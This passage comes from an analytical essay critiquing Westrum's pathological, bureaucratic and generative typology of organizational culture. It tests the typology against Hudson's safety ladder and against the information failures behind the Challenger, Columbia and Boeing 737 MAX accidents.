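Requisite imagination is easy to recognize in hindsight. Once the wave had come over the wall, Shimazaki looked farsighted and the committees dull. But committees hear many warnings, and speakers on safety rarely mention the ones that come to nothing. Kim concedes in a podcast on Westrum's work that people with perfect knowledge of the past can always find a better decision, but that this doesn't tell them whether they would decide better next time.

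Westrum's list of hidden events has the same weakness. It includes meteorites and child abuse because they turned out to be real. If few people report UFOs, that may be because witnesses fear ridicule or because there is little to report, and the concept of a hidden event provides no way to determine which.

Peryer says that in fields such as aviation and health, the organizations with the fewest accidents have the most requisite imagination. He gives no data and no way to measure requisite imagination. If observers credit an organization with imagination because it has had few accidents, the claim is true by definition. Weick's work on "high-reliability organizations" may have a similar problem, because he selects them partly for having fewer accidents than expected.

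Looking at what people do before anything goes wrong is more promising. PSNet's *Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters* (2014) summarizes a commentary by Carl Macrae, who wants hospitals to spot workarounds early and routinely investigate the causes of errors, so that they find latent hazards before a disaster. An outsider could check whether a hospital does this, and could also ask for dated records of what staff thought might fail, how they checked, and what they found, including the many worries that proved groundless.

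Even then, a long list of discovered faults could mean that people search well or that the organization has many faults. One way to tell which is to plant a fault and see whether anyone finds it. A depot could fit a worn brake pad to a bus that is due for inspection and will not leave the yard. The Nimbus 7 satellite team could have fed its software artificially low ozone readings and learned that it rejected them, without needing to know that the ozone hole existed. But someone would first have had to think of trying low readings, so this kind of test can only cover dangers that somebody has already imagined.

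## Objections to sorting organizations into three types

The typology as a whole, like claims about requisite imagination, risks being true by definition. This is one of several objections to the idea itself that would matter even if Westrum had much more evidence.

### Circularity

Observers call an organization generative partly because its people welcome those who report problems and investigate failures when they occur. Handling trouble well largely means doing those things. So saying that a bus depot dealt well with a report of soft brakes because it is generative describes the same behaviour twice without explaining it.

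Westrum's wording leaves his typology open to the objection that it is circular. In 2004 he described generative organizations as those with good information flow, but he also treated good flow as something their culture produces. In his 2016 talk he gave a second definition, under which information flow is better the more effectively people use the information in the organization. Under that definition, an organization that uses its information badly cannot have excellent information flow.

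Westrum's best defence is that the rows of his table describe different things, so whether they go together is a question of fact. Suppose an observer sees a depot manager reject a driver's idea for a better route, and predicts that the manager will punish the next driver who reports a fault. The prediction could be wrong, so it is not true by definition. Similarly, calling a friend punctual doesn't explain why he was on time today, but it helps to predict when he will arrive tomorrow. An observer can also study leaders' priorities separately, for instance by noting what the manager asks about on Monday mornings. Accidents do not appear in the table, so a link between an organization's type and its accidents would not be true by definition either.

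This defence only works if observers assign the type before they know how the trouble ended. Westrum mostly chose his cases knowing the outcome.

### Three types or one scale

As Westrum first described them, the three types differ in kind, because a concern for rules is not a midpoint between a concern for power and a concern for the mission. Yet in his 2021 talk Westrum ranks the types by whether their flow of information is high, medium or low, and Peryer calls the model the "Westrum Continuum", which implies that an organization can become slightly more generative from one year to the next.

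Patrick Hudson, who studied the causes of accidents with funding from Shell, turned the three types into a five-stage ladder. Hudson (2014), in *The Human Factor*, says he first presented the ladder at a workshop in Tokyo in 1992, and that James Reason had a version with about eight stages. The descriptions below follow *Methodology for the Determination of a Process Safety Culture Index*, and the depot examples are invented.

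| Stage | Attitude to safety | At the bus depot |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Business goals come first, and the main worry is getting caught by the regulator | The manager hides worn brake pads from the inspector |
| Reactive | The organization takes safety seriously but acts only after incidents | Mechanics check the pads after a crash |
| Calculative | Managers run safety through systems and collect a lot of data | The manager keeps a spreadsheet of pad thickness that drivers never see |
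| Proactive | The workforce gets involved and takes over some of the initiative | Drivers and mechanics help decide what to check |
| Generative | People at every level take part and see safety as part of the business | Anyone who notices wear has it dealt with as part of running buses |

Hudson's ladder gives managers a next step. The manager of a rule-bound depot who is told only to become generative has little guidance, while on the ladder a possible next step is to involve the drivers. Hudson calls it a roadmap, and says that after a workshop in 2000 several companies, including Shell, Exxon, BP and Chevron, agreed to fund a study of it. The ladder also has a stage for organizations that act only after an accident, which Westrum's table lacks.

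However, Hudson's ladder describes how an organization pursues safety, while Westrum's table is mainly about what people do with information and with those who bring it. Hudson's calculative stage leaves out the defence of departmental territory. His pathological stage, with its fear of the regulator, is closer to Westrum's 1988 description than to his 2004 one, so two researchers could use "pathological" for different companies. A ladder also suggests that organizations move up one stage at a time, but the culture of the USS Benfold changed within months, and Peryer says in his interview with Hastie that start-ups tend to begin as generative and may develop silos as they grow.

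Ranking can also change how organizations behave. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, warn that organizations may do whatever it takes to look better in a ranking. Consultants can keep selling their services by telling clients that they have come a long way and still have a long way to go. Dekker and Nyce cite Westrum's 1993 work as an example of this kind of ranking.

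Westrum's typology ranks organizations on a single scale, unlike other typologies. *Organizational culture and leadership behaviors* describes a typology with two axes, one for whether an organization looks inward or outward and one for whether it favours control or flexibility. This typology places trust and open communication in its "group" culture and experimentation in its "developmental" culture. Westrum puts all of these in the generative type, although an organization might have trust and open communication without experimentation, or the reverse.

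### Mixed profiles

An organization can have traits of more than one type. For example, a depot manager might thank drivers who report faults, as in a generative organization, but tell anyone who suggests a better route never to bring it up again, as in a pathological one.

Suppose an observer scores each of the typology's seven rows, giving 1 point for a pathological answer, 2 for a bureaucratic one and 3 for a generative one. One bus depot scores 3 for messengers, 1 for novelty and 2 for everything else, for a total of 14 and an average of 2. A second depot scores 2 on every row, so it has the same average and both count as bureaucratic. But a report of soft brakes gets an answer in the first depot and goes into a tray in the second. A passenger deciding which bus to board would find the score for messengers useful, but not the average.

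Westrum can reply that he describes tendencies, and that such depots are rare. He could also argue that they don't last, because drivers whose ideas meet with contempt may conclude that the manager doesn't want to hear from them and stop reporting faults too. This is plausible, but some organizations have good reason for a mixed profile. The head of a nuclear power plant may want staff to report everything and improvise nothing. The table also has no separate entry for refusing a new idea after a fair hearing, which is different from crushing it. If mixed profiles turn out to be common and stable, a list of seven scores would be more useful than a type.

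### Team, department or company

The typology sorts "organizations", but Westrum applies it to flight decks with two or three people, to a ship, to hospital units and to whole companies. A unit can be a different type from the larger organization it belongs to. In his account, China Lake was a generative laboratory inside a bureaucratic navy.

Peryer says that when he asks teams about their culture, they are nearly always most positive about their own team and say the problem is with another. They may be flattering themselves, but even if every team is right about itself, a company made up entirely of generative teams could still handle information badly. Ten teams form 45 pairs, and news of a fault can get lost between any two that depend on each other. DORA similarly warns against looking at team cultures without asking how they interact with the wider organization.

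Peryer also thinks that most small units are generative by nature. This seems to conflict with some British research that Westrum mentions in his 2022 talk, in which people working in pharmacies did not think their organizations were generative. They may have been judging the company that owned the pharmacy instead of the few people behind the counter, so both claims could be true. Users of the typology can deal with these problems by saying which unit they mean and assessing the links between units separately, instead of just calling a large company "generative".

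### Leaders as the cause

Westrum traces culture to leaders' priorities, but leaders also work under pressure from markets, regulators and professions. Lindhout and Reniers (2022), in *The "Transparency for Safety" Triangle*, observe that some organizations hold back safety information because they fear competitors will discover their trade secrets, or because they hesitate to alert the authorities. Even a manager who welcomes bad news may have to keep it inside the company.

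Professions have their own rewards and punishments. Dekker and Nyce point out that junior surgeons need letters of recommendation from senior surgeons to advance. They still need those letters when a hospital director urges them to speak up. Dekker and Nyce also cite Valery Legasov, a Soviet scientist who saw the Chernobyl accident as the culmination of how the Soviet Union had run its economy for decades. They complain that safety researchers dismiss such explanations because they seem to excuse individuals.

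The Benfold is good evidence for Westrum here, because the captain changed while the ship and the navy stayed the same. According to Westrum, the crew had cheered when the previous captain left. He also argues that Boeing's generative culture survived its 747 airliner crisis, when a recession and engine trouble nearly ruined the company and it laid off 60,000 people. In his view the culture declined only later, under Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas after the merger and wanted it to focus on making money. Stonecipher told an employee who protested that he was changing Boeing's culture that he intended to change it.

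The Boeing story fits the explanation that the market changed the culture almost as well as the explanation that the leader did. Stonecipher reached the top through a merger, and Westrum himself says the share price rose as product quality fell. If investors reward a change of culture, it is hard to say whether the leader or the market caused it. Leaders probably decide much of how outside pressure reaches their staff, but that pressure also affects who gets to lead and what they can reward.

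### Bureaucracy as second best

Placing the bureaucratic type below the generative one may undervalue formal rules. The management scholars Paul Adler and Bryan Borys argued in 1996 that some rules are meant to force compliance from people whom managers expect to shirk, while others help people who already want to do the job well. They called the first kind coercive and the second enabling.

Adler and Borys name four features of enabling rules, which a checklist for testing brakes can illustrate. Drivers can get the list corrected if a step is wrong (repair). The list gives the reason for each step (internal transparency) and shows how the test fits in with the rest of the depot's work (global transparency). Drivers may also depart from it when they have good reason to (flexibility). A list like this spreads knowledge that might otherwise stay in one mechanic's head. Working with it is quite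 unlike working in the bureaucratic safety culture described in *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management*, where workers comply strictly with rules from above and procedures make their contributions uniform.

Some evidence on rule-breaking supports the distinction. In Hudson's study of 95 North Sea oil and gas staff, the main predictors of breaking rules included poor planning and the expectation that people would have to bend the rules to get the work done. When someone breaks a rule to get the work done, managers who only punish the offender will miss what the violation shows about the rule.

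Westrum could accept all of this, because he objects to a preoccupation with rules. A depot with a thick manual could still be generative if its staff can question and change it. The label "rule oriented" does not make this clear, so someone filling in a survey might mark down a company just for having many procedures.

The table's entry for bureaucratic organizations, "failure leads to justice", raises a similar problem, because justice does not seem like a fault. Kim even writes that people see the bureaucratic organization as "just and merciful". Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) lists justice and fairness among the marks of a good safety culture, meaning that everyone agrees on the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and knows the consequences of crossing it. In 2016, Westrum himself recommended "a just culture rather than a punitive one" as a way to improve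 information flow.

These positions are compatible if the mistake is to stop at justice without asking why buses keep scraping the gatepost. The inquiry may even depend on a fair hearing, because drivers who expect unfair treatment will not say what happened. Hudson's flowchart for managers combines justice and inquiry by classifying rule-breaking as an organizational issue if the worker believed the job was impossible otherwise, and as a personal one if he did it for his own benefit.

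Under a "just culture" scheme, someone still has to decide whether an error deserves punishment. Dekker and Nyce argue that such schemes in hospitals partly restore managers' control over staff. They cite research in which nurses rated their hospitals' culture as less just than physicians did. Many staff also believed that the punishment for an error depended on who had made it.

### Power and conflict

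Dekker and Nyce also argue more broadly, following the safety researcher Stian Antonsen, that safety research portrays organizations as unrealistically harmonious. People at work have conflicting interests, and the more powerful ones often decide what counts as an error and whose account of an accident is accepted. A theory that treats poor information flow as a defect for managers to repair can leave out the people who benefit from it. In one of their examples, a court convicted a nurse of manslaughter after a fatal medication error. A doctor had written an ambiguous, unsigned order, which disappeared a few days after the death, so the nurse could never use it as evidence.

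The charge is only partly fair to Westrum, whose pathological type centers on power. But he treats power as a problem in one type of organization, while Dekker and Nyce find it in every workplace and at every rank. They write that nurses choose their tone and wording to push doctors into acting, and may threaten to report a doctor who refuses to do what the nurses think is right for a patient. Westrum's table has no obvious place for a messenger like this, who uses information as a weapon, perhaps for the sake of the mission.

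The idea of a shared mission can also hide disagreement. Bus drivers who want longer rest breaks and a manager who wants punctual buses may all sincerely believe they are serving passengers. If the manager decides what the mission is, a driver who objects may seem disloyal. Westrum would answer that a level playing field lets the driver be heard. Dekker and Nyce think it is probably naive to expect new ways of communicating to change who has power. But they offer a research agenda and do not show that a theory of power would predict accidents better than Westrum's typology.

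### Missions that are not safe

Suppose the drivers at a depot care only about beating the timetable. They trust one another, share what they know across departments, and tell new colleagues which speed cameras are broken. Pedestrians are in more danger because information flows so well.

Westrum concedes that information flow serves whatever goals people have. This applies to one of his favourite examples, China Lake, which made weapons. He says he was "kind of a peacenik" when he first heard of the Sidewinder missile, but he praises it for being cheaper and better than its rivals and for its record in Vietnam. A reader can admire how China Lake's engineers worked together without thinking that the missile made anyone safer.

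China Lake's engineers also got around their orders, developing the missile "illegally", as Westrum puts it, because they had decided the Navy needed it. He also praises John Houbolt, who went over his NASA superiors' heads to argue for the method that eventually took astronauts to the Moon. Both projects succeeded, but the same devotion to a mission could lead staff to evade a superior who had stopped a project because it was dangerous.

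Westrum replies that the conditions that favour information flow also tend to favour safety. This is most convincing where a danger threatens the mission. An unexplained fault in the Redstone rocket was bad for the programme, so von Braun had good reason to reward the engineer who admitted causing it. The reply is less convincing where the danger is to outsiders and removing it would slow the work. The leaders of a generative organization may then know about the danger and still accept it.

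### What evidence could settle

No study can decide whether a mission is worth pursuing or whose view of it should count, but several of the other objections can be tested. Suppose researchers recruited a hundred depots from several companies and had trained observers score every team on every row of the table. If scores on the different rows rose and fell together, mixed profiles would be rare. If the scores formed three clusters, that would support sorting teams into types, but a scale would describe an even spread better. If teams within a company differed as much as teams in different companies, giving the company a single type would make little sense.

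Researchers could test the influence of leaders by following depots that get a new manager while their owner, routes and regulator stay the same. The test would work better if the company moved its managers by rota, because companies often replace a manager after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better whoever was in charge.

The researchers would also have to measure culture and outcomes independently to answer the charge of circularity. Observers should score each depot's culture before the outcomes are known, and other people should collect the outcomes. Staff reports would be a poor measure of safety, because a depot with 20 brake faults whose drivers report 16 of them would appear less safe than one with 30 faults whose drivers report 6. Outside inspectors could instead measure the brake pads on every bus. The researchers should record punctuality and cost separately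 from safety, since a depot may be very good at reaching its goals without being safe.

Hudson's own evidence does not show whether Hearts and Minds, the improvement programme based on his ladder, works. He presents the accident rate of a single company from 2003 to 2011. Without similar companies that did not use the programme, nobody can tell how much of any change was due to it.

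## What the Challenger, Columbia and 737 MAX cases show

Westrum took most of his cases from books, news stories and other people's research. Official accident inquiries can offer better evidence, because investigators can call witnesses and collect memos that employees wrote before the accident. For the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, investigators collected enough evidence to trace the bad news from the people who first had it to the people who failed to pass it on or act on it.

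### Challenger

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that a joint in the right booster rocket had failed. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the company's work. Reports on an upcoming launch went from Thiokol to Marshall, then to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, and finally to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters.

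#### Warnings from 1977 to 1985

A 1977 test showed that pressure opened the joint slightly, although the designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission found no reply to them, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

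Hot gas first burned an O-ring in flight in November 1981. At the end of 1982 Marshall officially accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup, but managers there and at Thiokol kept treating it as one. As the burning recurred, they raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch until then, and gas got past the first ring in several of them. Thiokol's engineers concluded that cold made such leaks more likely. An 18-page briefing at Marshall included this conclusion, but by the headquarters review the briefing had shrunk to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

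That June, engineers inspecting a booster from another flight found that the first ring had never sealed and the ring behind it was damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each of the next six flights. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, wrote to the company's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, on 31 July 1985. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between the booster's segments, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order", with loss of life, and he asked for a team to solve the problem. Lund announced one three weeks later. By October, Boisjoly was complaining that management did not support the team, and his colleague Bob Ebeling began a report with "HELP!" Ebeling came to believe that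 Thiokol should stop shipping motors. When the Commission asked whether he had told anyone, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, drafted a request to close the seal problem, even though he was still trying to fix it. Asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error, but because of it the constraint did not come up at the last reviews.

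#### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted temperatures well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers asked for a conference call with Marshall, and the Presidential Commission later reconstructed the call from testimony from both sides.

In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested alerting Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to.

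In the main call, which began at 8:45, Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would be slower to seal the joint. He said he couldn't quantify the danger when asked. Lund then recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later said he might have used some of those words, but that he was questioning whether the data justified a new rule on the eve of a launch.

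Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Russell, who was in the room in Utah, says in Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) that he still regrets not telling NASA about the dissenting view.

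Thiokol had commercial reasons to please NASA. Its $800 million contract was up for renewal, and it faced a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. But Lund gave another explanation for changing his mind. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a rocket was ready, but that evening he was trying to prove that it would fail, which nobody could do.

The evidence also looked weaker than it was. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. The managers were comparing only the flights with damage, which ranged from 53 to 75 degrees and showed no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the flights without damage. O-rings had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above and on all 4 flights at 63 or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among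 the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. Both organizations had the figures, but neither had done this analysis. The engineers needed their information in a form that could persuade a sceptic, so better treatment of messengers would not have been enough.

#### What senior officials never heard

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but not the O-rings. Mulloy later told the Presidential Commission that the matter belonged at his level and that he and Thiokol had resolved it. At 5 a.m., he told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it. Lucas did not tell Aldrich or Moore either, because that was "not the reporting channel".

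Four senior officials, including Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. The Commission criticized Marshall's managers for a tendency to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. But Lucas told reporters the day after the hearings that he did not consider the process flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*.

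#### What happened to the engineers who testified

Two weeks after the accident, Mulloy told a closed hearing that everyone had agreed the temperatures were no problem. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, spoke up from the back of the room to say the company had recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees.

In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly describes what happened after the disaster. Company lawyers told the engineers to answer only yes or no. He gave the Commission his memos, and the president of Thiokol's aerospace division accused him of airing the company's dirty laundry but also told him to keep telling the truth. The company kept him away from NASA and from the main work of redesigning the joint. He stopped going to work in July 1986 and later qualified for disability pay. According to Axios' *unheard whistles*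 (2026), Ebeling called himself and four colleagues the Five Lepers.

Thiokol denied that it had transferred Boisjoly and McDonald to punish them. But the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* quotes its chairman, Charles Locke, as saying that the company paid people to work and "not to wander around the country gossiping with people". More than thirty senators protested the transfers. Michigan Public reports that Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of the redesign, though Boisjoly says McDonald only got his old job back. Either way, McDonald regained his position because politicians had leverage over Thiokol.

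#### Suppression or routine

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) found, according to Psych Safety's summary, that the managers made a mistake by conforming to the norms of their organization. She also found that nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. Her explanation differs from the most familiar account, in which managers under pressure silenced engineers who knew better.

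Vaughan calls the process the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how it worked with the O-rings. Engineers found damage, identified the cause and applied a fix. The shuttle came back safely, so the damage came to seem an acceptable risk. The next damaged ring looked normal because people compared it with the previous one and no longer with the original design, which allowed for no damage. Eventually NASA's tracking system did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody had to report it.

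Much of the record supports Vaughan. Thiokol's engineers had agreed to earlier flights, and Boisjoly accepted flying within the range of past experience. Mulloy did not hide the call from his superior, and he cited a rule about reporting levels as his reason for not telling Aldrich. The claim that nobody broke the rules is harder to defend. The Commission found that Marshall had not reported launch constraints to Aldrich's level, as NASA required. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that Reinartz may have violated policy by failing to report the call.

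The House committee also raised a more basic objection to explanations based on information flow. It agreed that Marshall should have passed on the warning but thought the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall had briefed headquarters in detail on the O-ring damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The committee added that NASA circulated too much information and gave little indication of what mattered. That criticism fits Westrum's definition of good flow, which includes relevance and a usable form, but his advice to welcome messengers would not have helped people who received the news and misjudged it.

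Several rows of Westrum's table fit the Challenger case. Responsibilities were narrow, since Mulloy and Lucas each had a reason why telling Aldrich was not his job. There was no bridging either, as neither man went around the official channel. Thiokol neglected its messengers before the accident, as a bureaucratic organization would, but its treatment of them after they testified looks more like the pathological type. The row on orientation fits badly, because Thiokol's managers wanted to satisfy a customer and NASA's wanted to keep to a schedule, and the table has no column for either aim. The row on novelty hardly applies.

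### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA changed its launch procedure so that contractors' objections would reach the people in charge. On Westrum's scale of responses, this was closer to a local fix than a global one, because it covered only objections that contractors raised before launch. Seventeen years later, the warnings about Columbia came largely from NASA's own engineers, after launch.

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. As the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, found that foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. NASA's original requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but managers had come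 to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem, much as they had once accepted burned O-rings.

#### Three requests for pictures

Analysts saw the strike on film the day after launch but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. The Board identified three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which military satellites or telescopes might have taken. The head of the group that analysed the film asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to look into getting them. A manager at the contractor United Space Alliance asked another NASA official a similar question. The third request came from Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage. He e-mailed his superior in engineering to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help.

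Hale and the other official contacted the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the pictures. The people she asked knew of none, and she had the request cancelled. Nobody asked Rocha's team, which wanted the pictures most. Its members took the refusal to mean that they had to show a need for the pictures, which they could not do without the pictures. The Board noted that they, like Thiokol's engineers before them, had to prove the shuttle was unsafe.

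On 22 January Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it he pointed to the NASA safety posters that urged employees to speak up if something was not safe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told investigators that he did not want to jump the chain of command and that he would defer to management, having already raised the matter with his superior.

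Two days later his team reported that it had found no threat to the crew, but it had used a computer model designed for much smaller debris and described large uncertainties. A manager gave Ham's meeting a short oral summary of the conclusion that left out most of the uncertainties. The 18-page briefing on the O-rings had lost its reference to temperature in much the same way.

#### Why Westrum calls this bureaucracy at its worst

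In his 2004 paper, Westrum contrasts the Columbia managers with the NASA staff who brought the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft home in 1970. The Apollo engineers worked across departments to find whatever the crew needed. The Columbia managers asked whether the request for pictures had come through the right channel before they asked whether the engineers needed them. As far as the record shows, nobody threatened Rocha, and respect for procedure was enough to keep him from sending his message.

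Neglected messengers, narrow responsibilities and an orientation towards rules fit the bureaucratic column well. Bridging fits less closely. Two managers used informal contacts with the military, but Ham stopped them, so the pathological entry, "discouraged", describes the outcome better than the bureaucratic entry, "tolerated". NASA also displayed the language of a generative organization on its walls, so a survey that asked staff whether managers encouraged them to report dangers might have produced good scores.

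The Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It referred to barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion", as quoted by Michigan Public. But the managers' beliefs about the danger also mattered. Ham had said early in the flight that there was not much anyone could do about foam damage. The Board later had NASA study whether the crew could have been rescued, and the engineers concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough. Managers who had believed from the start that a rescue was feasible would have had a stronger reason to look for damage.

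### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS. It was selling the MAX as an aircraft that pilots of earlier 737s could fly without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training.

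#### What people inside Boeing knew

In its final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had described the result as "catastrophic". Some of the Boeing employees who carried out safety checks on behalf of the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

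In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to work at low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabilizer farther. Mark Forkner, the company's chief technical pilot for the MAX, had been telling the FAA that MCAS operated only in rare conditions. That November he discovered the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. He did not correct the statement, and in January 2017 he reminded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the training requirements.

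In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager on Boeing's 737 production line, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes and that he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He recommended stopping the line. By his account, when he told the executive that the military would stop in such a case, the executive replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Investigators did not find that factory errors had caused either 737 MAX crash, so the exchange shows how Boeing responded to a messenger but does not explain the accidents.

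#### What reached the regulator

Information also failed to move within the FAA. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, while key certification engineers and the people who set training requirements said they did not. In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA officials who let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix had this warning, just as the NASA officials who made a similar decision after the headquarters briefing in 1985 had theirs.

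In January 2021 Boeing admitted to the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, Forkner. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, but later settled again. A judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025.

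In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered the FAA to convene reported that Boeing's senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture. It also found that Boeing's reorganization of the staff who act for the FAA had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation. The panel had started work before January 2024, when the cover over an unused exit blew off a MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not refitted four bolts. In June 2025, the NTSB attributed the accident to inadequate training, guidance and oversight in Boeing's factory.

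#### Which type was it?

Westrum thinks Boeing's new leaders made a generative company bureaucratic. The engineer who got no answer and the separate teams at Boeing and the FAA fit the bureaucratic type, but concealment from a regulator does not. The concealment is closer to Westrum's 1988 description of the pathological type than to his 2004 one, since the inquiries found more evidence of concern for cost and schedule than for anyone's personal power. The case is also hard to place in the typology's row on failure, because the prosecution of one pilot can look like scapegoating or justice, depending on how much his superiors knew.

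Fear of retaliation played some part. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey predates the crashes, so hindsight could not have affected the answers. But without similar figures from other manufacturers, it is unclear whether Boeing was unusual.

### What accident cases can show

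The three cases show that bad news can be stopped on its way up an organization in several ways. A superior may punish the messenger, a summary may omit the important point, a manager may decide that the matter belongs at his own level, or an engineer may respect the chain of command too much to send an e-mail. A single well-documented case is enough to refute the idea that information stops only where people are afraid. The cases also support part of Westrum's theory, since the managers' preoccupation with schedules and channels visibly affected what their subordinates said and to whom.

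The Challenger, Columbia and 737 MAX cases cannot show how often an ignored warning leads to disaster. Investigators study accidents, and in any large project someone has usually objected to something. Suppose managers overruled an engineer's warning in 900 of 1,000 projects, and 10 of the 1,000 ended in disaster for reasons unrelated to the warnings. On average, investigators would still find an overruled warning in 9 of the 10 disasters. To learn whether overruling engineers is dangerous, they would also need to study the 990 projects that did not end in disaster.

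One warning about Challenger turned out to be unrelated to the accident. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because ice on the launch tower might hit the vehicle. NASA's managers consulted their own engineers and went ahead. The Presidential Commission criticized the decision but found that the ice had not caused the accident. If the O-rings had held, few people would remember Rockwell's warning or Boisjoly's. If the ice had destroyed the shuttle, Rockwell might now be the standard example of a messenger who spoke too vaguely, and Boisjoly might look like an engineer who had worried about the wrong thing.

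Hindsight also affects how people classify an organization. Anyone who knows that Columbia was lost will read Ham's question about a formal requirement as bureaucratic obstruction. If the shuttle had landed safely, the same question might look like a sensible way to handle conflicting requests. The Columbia case is also not an independent check on the Challenger case, because Vaughan advised the Columbia board and helped it compare the two accidents. The investigators therefore already had her explanation in mind when they examined the evidence.

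Researchers might be able to run a fairer test using NASA's records. Hardy testified that the argument with Thiokol was not unlike the discussions before many other flights. Researchers could collect every objection raised in the reviews before shuttle launches, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and have independent readers score how managers responded. They could then compare the flights where managers dismissed objections with those where managers investigated them. But NASA lost only two shuttles in the first 113 shuttle missions, far too few to reveal a pattern, so the researchers would have to count lesser failures, such as damaged seals and tiles.

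## Studies of hospital teams and psychological safety

Hospital units are easier to compare than shuttle launches because a large hospital has many units doing similar work, and their staff make enough mistakes to count. In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studied how organizations learn, joined a team of Harvard researchers counting medication errors. Westrum relied on her results more than on any other study when he defended his typology in 2004. Her results also led her to the concept of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can speak up, ask questions or admit errors without being punished or humiliated.

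### Drug errors in eight hospital units

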